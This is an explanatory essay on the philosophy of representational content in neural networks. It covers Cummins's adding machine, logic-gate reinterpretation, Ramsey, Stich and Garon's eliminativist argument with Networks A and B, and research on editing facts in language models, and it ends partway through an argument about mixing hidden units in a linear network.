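# Representational content in neural networks: why inputs and outputs can be read and hidden activations often cannot

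## What does it mean for an input or an output to have content?

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. These networks recognise faces, turn speech into text and, as language models, write essays and computer code. An observer can usually tell what goes in and what comes out, such as a photograph, a sentence, or a verdict of "true" or "false". In between, the network produces many more numbers, and the observer often cannot say what any of them stands for, or whether they stand for anything.

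Philosophers discuss this question as a problem of representational content. It became an active topic in the 1980s with connectionism, a movement in cognitive science that tried to explain mental abilities with neural networks and so challenged the older view of the mind as a machine that manipulates strings of symbols. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, now face the same problem in vastly larger systems. The content of inputs and outputs needs some explanation too, though nearly everyone takes it for granted. A photograph reaches a network as a list of numbers, and hidden activations are also lists of numbers. If the photograph's numbers are about a face and the hidden activations are about nothing in particular, there must be a reason for the difference.

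### Units, weights and activations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* sorts the units of a network into three classes. Input units receive the material to process, output units hold the result, and hidden units lie between them, often in several layers. Every unit has an activation, which is a number, and every connection between two units has a weight, which is also a number and may be negative. To find the activation of a hidden unit, the computer multiplies the activation of each sending unit by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a simple function *f* that, for instance, squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

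*a* = *f*(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*)

Suppose a hidden unit receives the activations 1, 0 and 1 over connections with the weights 0.5, −2 and 1.5, and has a bias of −1. The sum is 0.5 + 0 + 1.5 − 1 = 1. The logistic function, a common choice for *f*, turns this into a hidden activation of about 0.73. "Hidden" means only that the unit is neither an input nor an output, and anyone with access to the network can print its activation. A layer's activations at one moment form an activation pattern, which mathematicians treat as a single vector. The space of all the layer's possible patterns is its activation space.

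Designers usually set the weights by training the network rather than by hand. Backpropagation, the most widely used method for training on examples, requires a large set of inputs, each paired with the desired output. The encyclopedia's example is a network that sorts photographs of faces into male and female. It has one input unit for the brightness of each pixel and two output units, one per category. The weights start at random values. The training program presents a photograph, compares the two outputs with the desired ones, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the difference. Training typically takes hundreds of thousands of these adjustments, and if it goes well, the network also sorts faces that were not in the training set.

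A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The network takes in the text so far and outputs the probability that each token on the list comes next. The surrounding program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer appears one token at a time.

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) distinguished local from distributed representations, a distinction that Plaut and McClelland (2010) defend against a later critic in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*. In a local representation, one unit stands for one item, while in a distributed representation, many units carry each item and each unit helps to carry many items. Whether a layer is local or distributed depends on which items one asks about. Plaut and McClelland's example is a 1981 model of reading that has a layer of units for letters (one for each letter in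 each position) and above it a layer with one unit for each word. The word "time" activates four letter units. The letter layer is a local representation of letters but a distributed representation of words, since four units carry "time" and the unit for an initial *t* also serves "tune" and "tape".

Even in a local scheme, activity can be misleading. The input "blur", for example, partly activates the unit for "blue". On Plaut and McClelland's account, an activation pattern represents the present input, while the learned knowledge that produces the pattern lies in the weights. If someone deletes the unit for "time" and its connections, the model can no longer recognize "time" as a word, regardless of activity in the letter units.

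### Content, vehicle and error

The *content* of a state is what the state is about, such as a letter or a face, in the sense that the state can be correct or mistaken about it. The *vehicle* is the physical or numerical state that carries the content. An *interpretation* is a mapping, chosen by an observer, from such states to things or propositions.

In the printed sentence "It is raining", the ink is the vehicle, the claim about the weather is the content, and a reader who knows English already has the interpretation. On a dry day the sentence is false. A puddle is also connected with rain, perhaps more reliably than most sentences about the weather, but a puddle left by a hose on a dry day is not false. A state with content can be wrong, while a state that merely correlates with something cannot. This test is demanding, because a state can be mistaken only if there is a standard that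 it fails to meet. Much of the difficulty with neural networks is explaining where such a standard could come from.

Describing the vehicle also takes some interpretation. Frances Egan, a philosopher of psychology, points out in *How to think about mental content* that describing something as a symbol, or as a node in a network, already takes a good deal of abstraction and idealisation. For example, the activation 0.73 is an interpretation of electric charges in a chip. Hardly anyone disputes that interpretation, since engineers built the chip to support it. The dispute is over what the number represents.

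### The adding machine

*Interpretational Semantics* (Cummins, 1989) gives a useful account of that step for a simple case, a machine that adds. Numbers are not physical, so no machine can take one in or put one out. Cummins says that the machine adds by using numerals, which are physical, and he describes it on two levels.

On the lower level there are only key presses and displays. The user presses *clear*, a key for the first number, *plus*, a key for the second number and *equals*, and the display lights up. Cummins writes *g* for the function that takes each sequence of presses to the display that follows it. The machine "satisfies" *g*, in his terms, because *g* relates states that the machine literally has. On the upper level is addition, a function from pairs of numbers to numbers. An interpretation *I* connects the levels. The machine "instantiates" addition if, for any sequence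 of presses *x* and display *y*,

*g*(*x*) = *y* if and only if +(*I*(*x*)) = *I*(*y*).

He calls this the Tower Bridge picture, after the London bridge with its two parallel spans.

Suppose someone enters 2 + 3. On the lower span, pressing *clear*, *2*, *plus*, *3*, *equals* causes certain segments of the display to light in the shape of a 5. This is a physical process involving switches and currents, not numbers. On the upper span, *I* maps the sequence of presses to the pair (2, 3), and addition maps that pair to 5. *I* also maps the lit shape to the number 5, so running the machine and interpreting its display gives the same number as interpreting the presses and adding. One agreement proves little, because the two routes must also agree for the other pairs, so that 1 and 4 lead to the same shape and 2 and 4 to a different one.

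Suppose that the display shows a 6 instead, perhaps because a contact is worn. The machine still obeys the laws of electricity. The 6 is a mistake because, under *I*, the presses stand for 2 and 3, and 6 is not their sum. Without *I*, the display would be unusual but not wrong. Yet there would be no reason to adopt *I* if the machine did not get most of its sums right. Cummins accepts that misrepresenting therefore differs only in degree from not representing at all. A machine that occasionally errs misrepresents a few sums, while one that lights up at random represents no numbers. He draws no sharp line between the two, and it is hard to see where he could draw one.

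Cummins argues that the numerals printed on an adding machine's keys do not settle what its inputs and outputs represent. He imagines a machine whose keys are mislabeled and whose display wires are crossed. Suppose the shapes 5 and 8 are swapped on the display. Anyone who reads ordinary numerals will see 2 + 3 = 8. But if we interpret the displayed 8 as five and the displayed 5 as eight, the output is again the sum of the inputs in every case. The shape has one meaning for people who know numerals and another in the system, and we call the display scrambled because the two meanings differ. Cummins also imagines archaeologists finding the device. They know from documents that it is an adding machine, and they can turn its handle, but until they find the mapping they can neither enter numbers to add nor read the result.

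Cummins tries to limit how freely observers may revise the interpretation, since otherwise a machine could seem to represent anything, but he only partly succeeds. He rules out reading the adding machine as a multiplier. The entries 2, 2 and 1, 3 both produce the display 4, but their products are 4 and 3, so the interpreter would have to ignore the display and work out each product from the keys. In a legitimate interpretation, he writes, "the system has to do the work, not the interpretation function". He calls such an interpretation direct but admits that he cannot define directness, partly because a huge lookup table could hide the interpreter's calculation. He also has no general rule to exclude an interpretation on which the display 5 stands for Richard Nixon and every other display stands for its usual number, although this reading is clearly contrived, since nothing the machine does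 with its 5 corresponds to anything Nixon does.

Even Cummins's informal restrictions leave some extra interpretations. A machine that simulates addition also simulates various obscure functions on code numbers for arithmetical expressions. Cummins accepts this because the extra simulation doesn't spoil the explanation of how the machine adds. His answer seems right for an adding machine, since we set out to understand addition. It is less satisfying when nobody knows beforehand what the system might be representing.

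### Where the content of inputs and outputs comes from

In a neural network, observers rarely have to search for the mapping at the two ends. Several things supply it.

One way for an input or output to have content is for the designer to choose a code for it. In the face-sorting network, the designer decided that a given input unit would receive the brightness of a given pixel, and a program puts that brightness there every time. Anyone can learn what the unit means by reading the documentation. NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg built in 1987 to read English aloud, also had a designed code for its outputs, which were phonetic symbols in a format for a speech synthesizer. But an output code only describes what the designer intends until the network behaves accordingly. Cummins makes the point with a bridge-playing program in which a programmer has named a data structure "K-clubs",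 meaning the king of clubs. If the program plays hopeless bridge, nothing in it represents the king of clubs, despite the label. Likewise, an output unit called "male" in an untrained face-sorting network does not yet represent being male, because it responds to photographs more or less at random.

Training targets make the network behave as its designer planned, and they also set a standard for correct outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 network, which learned to produce the past tense of 460 English verbs in about 200 rounds of training. Partway through, it treated irregular verbs as regular and gave "broked" for "break". We can call this a mistake without any theory of what happened inside the network, because the training set paired "break" with "broke". If the targets differ from the designer's plan, the network learns to match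 the targets. For example, if someone had swapped "male" and "female" throughout the face network's training set, the unit labelled "male" in the designer's diagram would have come to respond to women.

An answer can be correct even if it doesn't match its target. If a photograph of a woman is labeled "male" by mistake, a network that answers "female" misses its target but is right about the woman. The content of its answer depends on what people mean by "female".

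That standard comes from public language, and it matters more the more a network deals in words. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman trained a network to predict the next word in sentences built from a vocabulary of 23 English words. He counted it as successful when only the output units for grammatically possible continuations were active. The grammar, which existed before the network, determined which continuations were possible. Language models inherit far more from public language. The word "Canberra" names a city because of how English speakers use it, and it would do so even if nobody had ever built a language model. Externalist philosophers accordingly trace the content of what language models write to such relations with speakers and the world. A single token may be a meaningless fragment of a word, in which case the content belongs to the sentence the fragments form.

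A language model's output can match its training target and still be false, given what its words mean in public language. During training on text, the target is whatever token came next in that text. If the text was a confused traveller's post, "Sydney" may be the correct prediction after "The capital of Australia is", even though the resulting sentence is false. Readers judge the output by its truth, usually without noticing that this is a different standard from the one used in training.

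The remaining source of content is whoever or whatever uses the output. A synthesizer turned each of NETtalk's symbols into a sound, and people could hear the result improve from noise to babble, then to something like English double-talk, and finally to fairly good pronunciation. William Ramsey has a related notion, input-output representation, on which the task a system performs gives its inputs and outputs their roles.

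*Intentionality and Cognitivism* (McClamrock, 1984) reports an example from Georges Rey that illustrates how content depends on users. A computer goes through exactly the same states on two days. On Wednesday, Jimmy Carter reads the punched cards, and the holes refer to Brezhnev, Vienna and 100-megaton bombs. On Thursday, the chess champion Boris Spassky reads the same holes as moves and pieces.

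Cummins doubts that use can narrow content down as far as some philosophers hope. Use does seem to decide whether something is a symbol at all. Eggs could represent something, but cooks use them as an ingredient in hollandaise sauce, not as symbols. Use cannot decide between two interpretations with the same structure, though, because any use that suits one suits the other. For example, a robot's states might track its surroundings but be equally well read as calculating a numerical function of the same form, and the robot picks up rubbish just as well on either reading. This is a good objection to the idea that a mechanical user settles everything about content. It doesn't apply to Carter and Spassky, who can settle how to read the cards because Carter was already thinking about missiles and Spassky about chess, but their example leaves open where a reader's own contents come from.

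### Black boxes and relabelled gates

None of these sources requires looking inside the system. John Haugeland's *The nature and plausibility of Cognitivism* (1978) described a style of psychology that interprets inner states and processes as meaningful. He used the term *intentional black box* for a system that makes sense under an interpretation of its inputs and outputs alone, leaving open what happens inside. Here "intentional" has the philosophical sense of being about something, which is unrelated to purposes.

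Strings need more than a translation to make sense. The stock example in Haugeland's *Semantic engines* (1981) is a chess computer, which prints strings that one can read as moves. A random generator restricted to the same notation would also print strings that each name a piece and a square, but its moves would soon be illegal, and the legal ones pointless. The chess computer's moves fit the position that the opponent's moves have produced, game after game, and this pattern justifies the interpretation. It doesn't justify any interpretation of what happens inside the computer. One chess computer might search through possible continuations while another looks up a stored reply to every position, and if the two always print the same moves, the same reading of the moves suits both. McClamrock likewise distinguishes computing the same function from computing it in the same way, which requires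 more.

*Semantic engines* also explains why looking inside a computer need not reveal what its tokens mean. Haugeland describes computers as automatic formal systems, devices that move tokens about according to rules, as in a game. His first example is peg solitaire, in which the player jumps pegs over one another on a board with 33 holes until one peg remains in the centre. His second uses two baskets and 33 dominoes, each labelled with a letter and a numeral. The player may move three dominoes with consecutive labels to the opposite baskets, provided that the middle domino and one of its neighbours are in the starting basket and the third is in the other. This is the same game as peg solitaire, because each domino corresponds to a hole, its basket shows whether the hole has a peg in it, and switching three dominoes is a jump. Haugeland says that mathematics and logic, considered as formal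 systems, are as meaningless as solitaire, because meaning has to do with the outside world and the rules of the game do not refer to it.

The question of what an input or output represents arises even for a simple electronic logic gate. Suppose a gate has two input wires and one output wire, each at either a high or a low voltage, and the output is high only when both inputs are high. Engineers normally let high stand for "true", but the gate's physical behavior is also compatible with letting low stand for "true".

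| Input voltages | Output voltage | Reading with high as "true" | Reading with low as "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| high, low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| low, high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| low, low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |

If high counts as "true", the device is an AND gate, because its output is true only if both inputs are true. If low counts as "true" instead, the same device is an OR gate, because its output is true if at least one input is. Of the sixteen possible gates with two inputs and one output, twelve become a different gate when we swap the labels. The remaining four copy or invert one input and ignore the other.

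Looking at what the gate is connected to helps us choose between the two readings, whereas Cummins's restriction to direct interpretations does not, since both are as simple as a reading can be. Suppose that each input comes from a door sensor that gives a high voltage when the door is closed, and that a bell rings when the output is low. The bell then rings if either door is open, so a householder will naturally call the gate an OR gate for open doors. If the same gate is instead connected to sensors that give a high voltage when a door is open, and to a bell that rings when the output is high, the bell rings only when both doors are open, and the natural description is AND.

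An observer who examines only the gate cannot tell whether it computes AND or OR, but philosophers disagree about what the wires contribute. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, argues that because the physical gate is the same in both settings, facts outside it must decide which function explains its success. He takes these to be facts about content, that is, about what the voltages represent. Egan accepts the outside facts but denies that they concern content. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she describes them as plain causal facts about how a difference in voltage at the sensors affects what the device does. Such facts may support a description in terms of representation, which she calls a gloss, but on her view the gloss does not explain the behaviour. In the case of the doors, her position seems simpler, since the sensors, the gate and the bell account for every ring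 without mentioning what a voltage means. However, her account gives up content as an explanation of what the device does, and many people who look for content in networks want that explanation.

We can therefore read inputs and outputs reliably in practice because of facts outside the device. Someone chose a code or supplied the targets, a community speaks the language, and the output rings a bell or goes to a reader. We have no such facts to go on for the hidden unit with the activation 0.73. Its inputs come from other units and its output goes to other units, the training set doesn't specify what its value should be, and no dictionary defines it. An engineer who builds an adding machine can say that a certain wire carries the one because she put it there to do that, but nobody chose the hidden unit's weights for a purpose we could look up. The unit may still stand for something, alone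 or as part of a pattern, or it may only pass an effect along from the inputs to the outputs.

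## What did philosophers find when they looked for stored beliefs inside a small network?

Everything a network has learned is in its weights and biases, so they are the natural place to look for lasting beliefs. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a small network to judge statements such as "Dogs have fur" and asked which part of it held the information that dogs have fur. They concluded that no part did, and that if human memory works the same way, people have no beliefs.

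An eliminativist about something holds that it doesn't exist. Most of us are eliminativists about witches, and chemists are eliminativists about phlogiston, a substance their predecessors thought burning objects gave off. Here the question is whether beliefs exist as folk psychology describes them, where folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. An eliminativist about beliefs has to show that the better theory contains nothing similar enough to beliefs to count as them. Finding mistakes in folk psychology isn't enough, since Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets and they still exist. Ramsey and colleagues admit that deciding what is similar enough is a judgment call.

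Their claim is also conditional: if certain connectionist models describe human memory correctly, then there are no beliefs. They take no position on whether the models are right. Someone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can accept the conditional and conclude that human memory doesn't work like these models.

### What people ordinarily assume about beliefs

Beliefs, desires, hopes and fears are propositional attitudes, meaning attitudes towards something that could be true or false, such as "the train is late". Ramsey and colleagues say that people ordinarily treat these attitudes as "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable" states that help cause other attitudes and, in the end, behaviour. They call these assumptions *propositional modularity*.

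A belief is "semantically interpretable" if it has content and that content matters to what the belief does. For example, people who see a dog nearby usually come to believe that there is a dog nearby, and this generalisation identifies the belief by what it is about.

"Functionally discrete" means that a person can gain or lose one belief at a time. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and forgotten nothing else. The story may be unlikely, but everyone understands it.

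The causal requirement is the most demanding. In one example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief would lead him to infer that the butler is lying. We ordinarily suppose that there is a fact about which one he used. He may have relied on his belief about the train and not thought of the hotel at all, in which case his belief about the hotel played no part in the inference.

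Older models of memory fit these assumptions easily. In a semantic network of the kind the psychologists Collins and Quillian proposed in the early 1970s, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. (Despite the name, this is a diagram of labelled items, not a neural network.) A modeller can delete the node for one proposition without changing the others. It also makes sense to ask whether a particular search of the memory reached the node for "Cats have paws".

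Ramsey and colleagues restrict their argument to connectionist models that meet three conditions. The model must spread its information widely over the weights and biases. Its individual hidden units must have no comfortable symbolic interpretation. The modeller must also offer it as an account of cognition itself, in competition with models like the semantic network. Otherwise, the neural network might just be the hardware on which a semantic network runs, and the beliefs would still exist at the higher level. The second condition is somewhat doubtful because it assumes that nobody can interpret the hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues print weights and an activation pattern for their own example, but they describe no attempt to work out what its hidden units respond to.

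### Network A

The example, Network A, has 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and 5 biases. The input for each proposition is 16 ones and zeros, 8 for the animal and 8 for the attribute.

| Proposition | Animal | Attribute | Correct answer | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true | training, A and B |
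| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | true | training, A and B |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | false | training, A and B |
| Cats have legs | 11001100 | 00111100 | true | test of A |
| Cats have scales | 11001100 | 00110000 | false | test of A |
| Fish have eggs | 11110000 | 11001000 | true | training, B only |

The training set had sixteen propositions, ten true and six false. Ramsey and colleagues trained the network by backpropagation until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. For the input "Dogs have fur", the hidden units had activations of (21, 75, 73, 12), presumably in hundredths, and the output was "true". The network also correctly classified "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", neither of which was in the training set.

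So the network has in some sense stored the information that dogs have fur. But every answer depends on many weights, biases and hidden units, and each weight contributes to the answers for many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no distinct part of the network represents any single proposition, and that it makes no sense to ask, as we can about Clouseau's beliefs, whether the representation of one proposition helped to produce a given answer.

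The codes give a reason for caution about this. In the attribute half, fur, paws, legs and fleas have four or more ones, while scales, fins and gills have two. In the training set, every statement about dogs or cats is true if its attribute has at least four ones and false if it has two, and the reverse holds for fish. This rule gives the right answer to all sixteen training propositions and both untrained ones.

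We don't know whether Network A learned this rule, but nothing in its training would have discouraged it. If it did, looking for the part that stores "Dogs have fur" is like looking inside an adding machine for the part that stores 2 + 3 = 5. Neither would have such a part, because each computes the answer from a rule. Failing to find one would tell us little about how a network stores facts that follow no rule, such as who was born where. The two correct answers on new propositions would also result more from the choice of codes than from anything about cats.

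### Network B

Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network, B, in the same way as network A, but added "Fish have eggs" to the training set. In a semantic network, the added proposition would be easy to locate. They report that the differences between A and B are "many and widespread", and that none of them corresponds to the added proposition.

They also conclude from the comparison that networks storing the same belief do not form a natural group in connectionist theory. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, as would any number of others trained on a few more or a few fewer propositions. But connectionist theory can describe nothing these networks have in common apart from getting the answer right. Folk psychology, by contrast, treats the people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group about which one can state laws.

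The comparison is weaker than it looks because training usually starts from random weights, and two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions from different starting weights would normally also differ throughout. To learn what the extra proposition changed, one would want to start both networks from the same weights, or train Network A several times and see how much the copies differ. The three philosophers describe neither check.

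The added proposition also has a location of sorts. The code for "eggs" begins with two ones, and the code for every other attribute begins with two zeros. The ninth and tenth input units are therefore at zero for all of the first sixteen propositions, and their connections pass on nothing, whatever their weights. Only eight connections lead from these two units to the hidden layer. An engineer could set the weights of those eight so that "Fish have eggs" produces the same hidden activations as "Fish have legs". Network B would then have lost only the added proposition, because it would answer "false" to "Fish have eggs" and give the same answers as before to the other sixteen.

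This depends on how the propositions happen to be coded, and it doesn't help with "Dogs have fur", which shares all its input units with other propositions. The eight connections would also affect "Dogs have eggs", so they have more to do with eggs than with the claim about fish. Still, Ramsey and colleagues go too far in calling it "quite senseless" to ask which features of Network B encode the added proposition, because the question has a partial answer in this case.

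### Three places where beliefs might be hiding

Some critics told Ramsey and colleagues that the networks were too small and simple to show anything about human memory. For instance, a person can be told once where the keys are, while a network has to go through its whole training again to learn a new fact. Ramsey and colleagues replied that their claim was conditional on such models being right about people. If the models are wrong, the conditional claim is still true but doesn't apply.

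Other critics thought that the network did store its propositions separately and that Ramsey and colleagues had failed to notice. A word processor may scatter one sentence over many memory addresses, so that nobody could find it by glancing at the memory. Someone who understood the system could still erase that sentence and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a network might have a hidden code of this sort, and that its discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of proof on the critic. That was a fair debating position in 1990, but it reduces their central claim to saying that nobody had yet found such a code, and only research on actual networks could show whether one exists.

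A more specific suggestion was that the belief is the activation pattern. When the network is given "Dogs have fur", the activations of its four hidden units form a pattern, which is a point in a four-dimensional space. Other propositions produce other points, and each point could be the network's encoding of its proposition. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, along with a great many other things, though you may not have thought about it today. A network has only one activation pattern at a time, and it has the pattern for "Dogs have fur" only while someone is presenting that proposition.

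Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested, roughly, that the lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. A sugar cube is soluble even when it is dry, and Network A is likewise disposed to reach a certain point in activation space whenever it receives "Dogs have fur". The reply is that these dispositions last but are not separate, because they rest on many of the same weights and biases. When the network responds to one proposition, there is no obvious sense in which its disposition to respond to a second helped while its disposition to respond to a third did not, so the network still has nothing that corresponds to Clouseau's two beliefs.

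### Lasting beliefs and passing patterns

The reply about kangaroos is convincing, but it shows only that a passing activation pattern cannot be a belief that someone has held for years. The pattern (21, 75, 73, 12) might still stand for something while it lasts, just as a spoken sentence can be true or false even though it lasts only a moment. Nothing in the argument about Networks A and B rules this out.

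Subject to the reservations above, Networks A and B give some support to the claim that a network's lasting knowledge doesn't divide into parts with one proposition each. That is different from claiming that hidden activations are about nothing. Ramsey and colleagues assume that individual hidden units have no comfortable interpretation, but they don't argue that whole patterns lack one, and researchers who grouped activation patterns by similarity had already begun to look for content there.

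Philosophers distinguish a standing belief, which a person has even when asleep, from an occurrent belief, which is active in a particular episode. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) suggests that a network's learning history and connection strengths might explain its standing beliefs, and the current pattern over its hidden units might explain its occurrent ones. She sees no reason to demand a single account of both. Theories on which the mind stores sentences in an inner code don't provide a single account either, because people have far too many standing beliefs to store a sentence for each. You presumably believed before today that no kangaroo has ever conducted an orchestra, but you probably hadn't stored a sentence to that effect.

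Even so, the absence of an objection does not show that a pattern has content. Training changes the hidden patterns gradually, and in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a later review of a book by the philosopher Andy Clark, Stich (1994) asks when they start to represent anything, whether they represent better as the network becomes more accurate, and when, if ever, they misrepresent. Cummins's account of the adding machine allows representation to come in degrees, which would explain the gradual start. The question about misrepresentation is harder. We can say that Network A would be wrong if it answered "false" to "Dogs have fur", but we have no similar standard for saying that 0.73 was the wrong activation for its third hidden unit.

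### Does a belief need a part of its own?

Egan also attacks the main argument. As she reconstructs it, Ramsey and colleagues argue that because no separate part of the network represents a given proposition, the representation of that proposition plays no causal role. She accepts the premise for many networks but points out that the conclusion doesn't follow. A representation spread over many units might still have effects, and people who study distributed representations generally assume that it does.

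She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists treat the gene as a single thing with a distinct effect, but the complex of molecules that makes it up may have no special significance in biochemistry and may not appear in any biochemical law. Even so, nobody denies that the gene causes the disease. Beliefs could likewise be separate causes at the level of psychology without being separate parts at the level of units and weights.

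This seems right, but it doesn't address the Clouseau example. Two genes consist of different molecules, so it is clear how one can be active while the other is not. In Network A, each answer depends on many weights that also help produce other answers. We still need an explanation of how a belief about a train could be active while a belief about a hotel, stored in many of the same weights, is idle.

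Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, trace the argument to the assumption that when the nodes and connections encoding one representation are causally active, so is every other representation encoded by the same nodes and connections. Their counterexample is a network that Egan describes as very simple and distributed, in which one can add or delete a single representation. Ramsey objected that no feature of their model was really both discrete and distributed. The same objection applies to the eight connections in Network B, which can be changed safely because the network does not use them for the other sixteen propositions. However, Ramsey largely gave up the claim that networks storing the same proposition have nothing describable in common.

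Clark proposed to identify the active belief by asking whether the person would have acted the same way without it, rather than by looking for a part of the network. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. Of these two beliefs, only the one about the crash is therefore a cause of the call. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich answers with Clouseau again. Suppose that Clouseau used his belief about the train, but without it might have remembered the hotel and drawn the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly count the train belief as inactive.

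The objection is sound, but it applies to any test of this simple form, because such tests fail when there is a backup cause. If a second gunman was waiting in case the first one missed, the victim would have died even without the first gunman's shot, but the first gunman still killed him. The test's failure doesn't show that there is no fact about which cause was at work.

### Do people really assume so much?

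Another reply is that folk psychology does not require beliefs to be discrete inner parts. On what Egan calls the minimalist view, people assume that beliefs are inner states that have content and cause behaviour, but assume nothing about how these states are built. Her best evidence is that children of six or seven can already explain what others do by their beliefs and desires, and nothing suggests that these children have opinions about cognitive architecture. Folk psychology could still be false on this view. For example, if most people turned out to be robots controlled by Martians, their behaviour would not come from their own beliefs. Discoveries about how weights are distributed would not show anything like that. Other critics also accept that nobody can readily find symbols in Network A, but they do not see this as a reason to give up folk psychology.

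In Egan's version of the example of Henry's nap, Henry forgets that he has unplugged the phone. Egan notes that he must then also have forgotten that he has unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by telephone. People therefore gain and lose related beliefs together. Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, similarly argues that common-sense beliefs are moderately interdependent, and that this is compatible with their being somewhat discrete. If so, requiring a network to be able to lose exactly one proposition holds it to a stricter standard than we apply to people.

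Stich came to think that philosophers, including himself, had been wrong to settle such matters by reflection alone, since finding out what ordinary people assume about beliefs takes empirical work. He also doubted the last step of the argument. Even if folk psychology makes many false claims about beliefs, whether it follows that there are no beliefs depends on what fixes the reference of the word "belief". If a word refers only to things that fit nearly everything a theory says about them, a few mistakes are enough to imply that beliefs don't exist, and neither do most of the things science now accepts. If a word can keep its reference however wrong the theory was, then "phlogiston" refers to oxygen, and phlogiston exists. In 1990 Stich and his colleagues had hoped for an account somewhere in between. In *Do True Believers Exist?* he says that he no longer thinks there is a correct account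 for such cases, and that eliminativism is probably neither true nor false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions the reply that Networks A and B are feed-forward networks. Activity in them runs once from input to output and does not persist, so they lack even short-term memory. A richer network might have whatever is missing from them.

### Removing one fact from a language model

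Language models are much richer than the small network and have learned a great many facts that follow no simple rule. An engineer can therefore run a more serious version of Henry's test on them by changing one fact and checking whether the others stay the same.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first tried to find where a model stored a fact. They gave it a prompt about the Space Needle, which it correctly completed with "Seattle". They then added noise to the tower's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, and restored the original hidden activations one at a time. Restoring certain activations in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, often brought the answer back. Next they computed a small change to the weights of one such layer to make the model give a new answer, for example that the Eiffel Tower is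 in Rome. In their tests, the model usually gave the new answer to rephrased prompts too, and most of its answers about similar subjects stayed the same.

This looked like the discrete code that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had conceded might exist, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) soon gave reason to doubt it. The paper compared the layers where restoring activations had the largest effect with the layers where editing worked best, and found almost no relation between them. Editing a layer can often change a model's answer about a fact even if the search located that fact in a different layer. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited weights had stored the fact, since the new weights may override an answer that comes from elsewhere in the network.

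Edits also tend to be too narrow. Someone who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would conclude that it is in Italy. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested for such consequences and found that the editing methods of the time often failed to produce them. If beliefs come in bundles, as Egan says, an edit that changes one sentence and none of its consequences has not changed a belief.

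Later work has improved the methods and made the tests harder. *AlphaEdit* (2025), by Fang, Jiang and colleagues, restricts each weight change to directions in activation space that the model hardly uses for a large sample of other facts, so its answers about those facts stay nearly the same. The eight connections in Network B can be changed safely for the same reason, but there the unused directions are two whole input units, which anyone can find by reading the codes. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), by Yang, Sun and colleagues, showed that many earlier tests were too easy because they gave the model the beginning of the correct answer as it wrote. When models had to answer ordinary questions unaided, the success rates of common methods fell from nearly perfect to well under half, and long series of edits seriously damaged the models.

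Engineers can therefore often change one answer without much harm to the others, which is more than Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument suggested. They have much more trouble changing all the related answers that should change too, and they can't tell from a successful edit where the model stored the fact.

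## Why does training settle the outputs but not the hidden activations?

Training corrects only a language model's outputs, and the hidden activations are a by-product. No one chooses where the model stores a fact, so no one can look up its location. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, wrote that hidden units are "never 'told' what their values should be, even during training".

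Anyone can check this in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. A common choice is the mean squared error, which for *P* training examples is

*L* = (1/2*P*) Σ ‖*ŷ*ₙ − *y*ₙ‖²

Here *ŷ*ₙ is the network's output for example *n*, *yₙ* is the target, and the bars give the distance between the two. Language models use a different loss, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability, but it also compares outputs with targets. Hidden activations affect either loss only through the output, so two networks that give the same outputs on every training example have the same loss, however different their hidden activations are.

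### Mixing the hidden units

A linear network shows how much freedom this leaves. In such a network, the function *f* does nothing and the biases are zero, so each layer only multiplies and adds. If *W*₁ is the table of weights from the inputs to the hidden units and *W*₂ the table from the hidden units to the outputs, then the hidden pattern is *h* = *W*₁*x* and the output is *y* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Take any invertible matrix *M*, which is a way of mixing the hidden activations that one can undo. Replace *W*₁ with *MW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*M*⁻¹. The new output is

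(*W*₂*M*⁻¹)(*MW*₁)*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*,

because *M*⁻¹ undoes *M*. The hidden pattern has changed from *h* to *Mh*, and the output is the same for every possible input.

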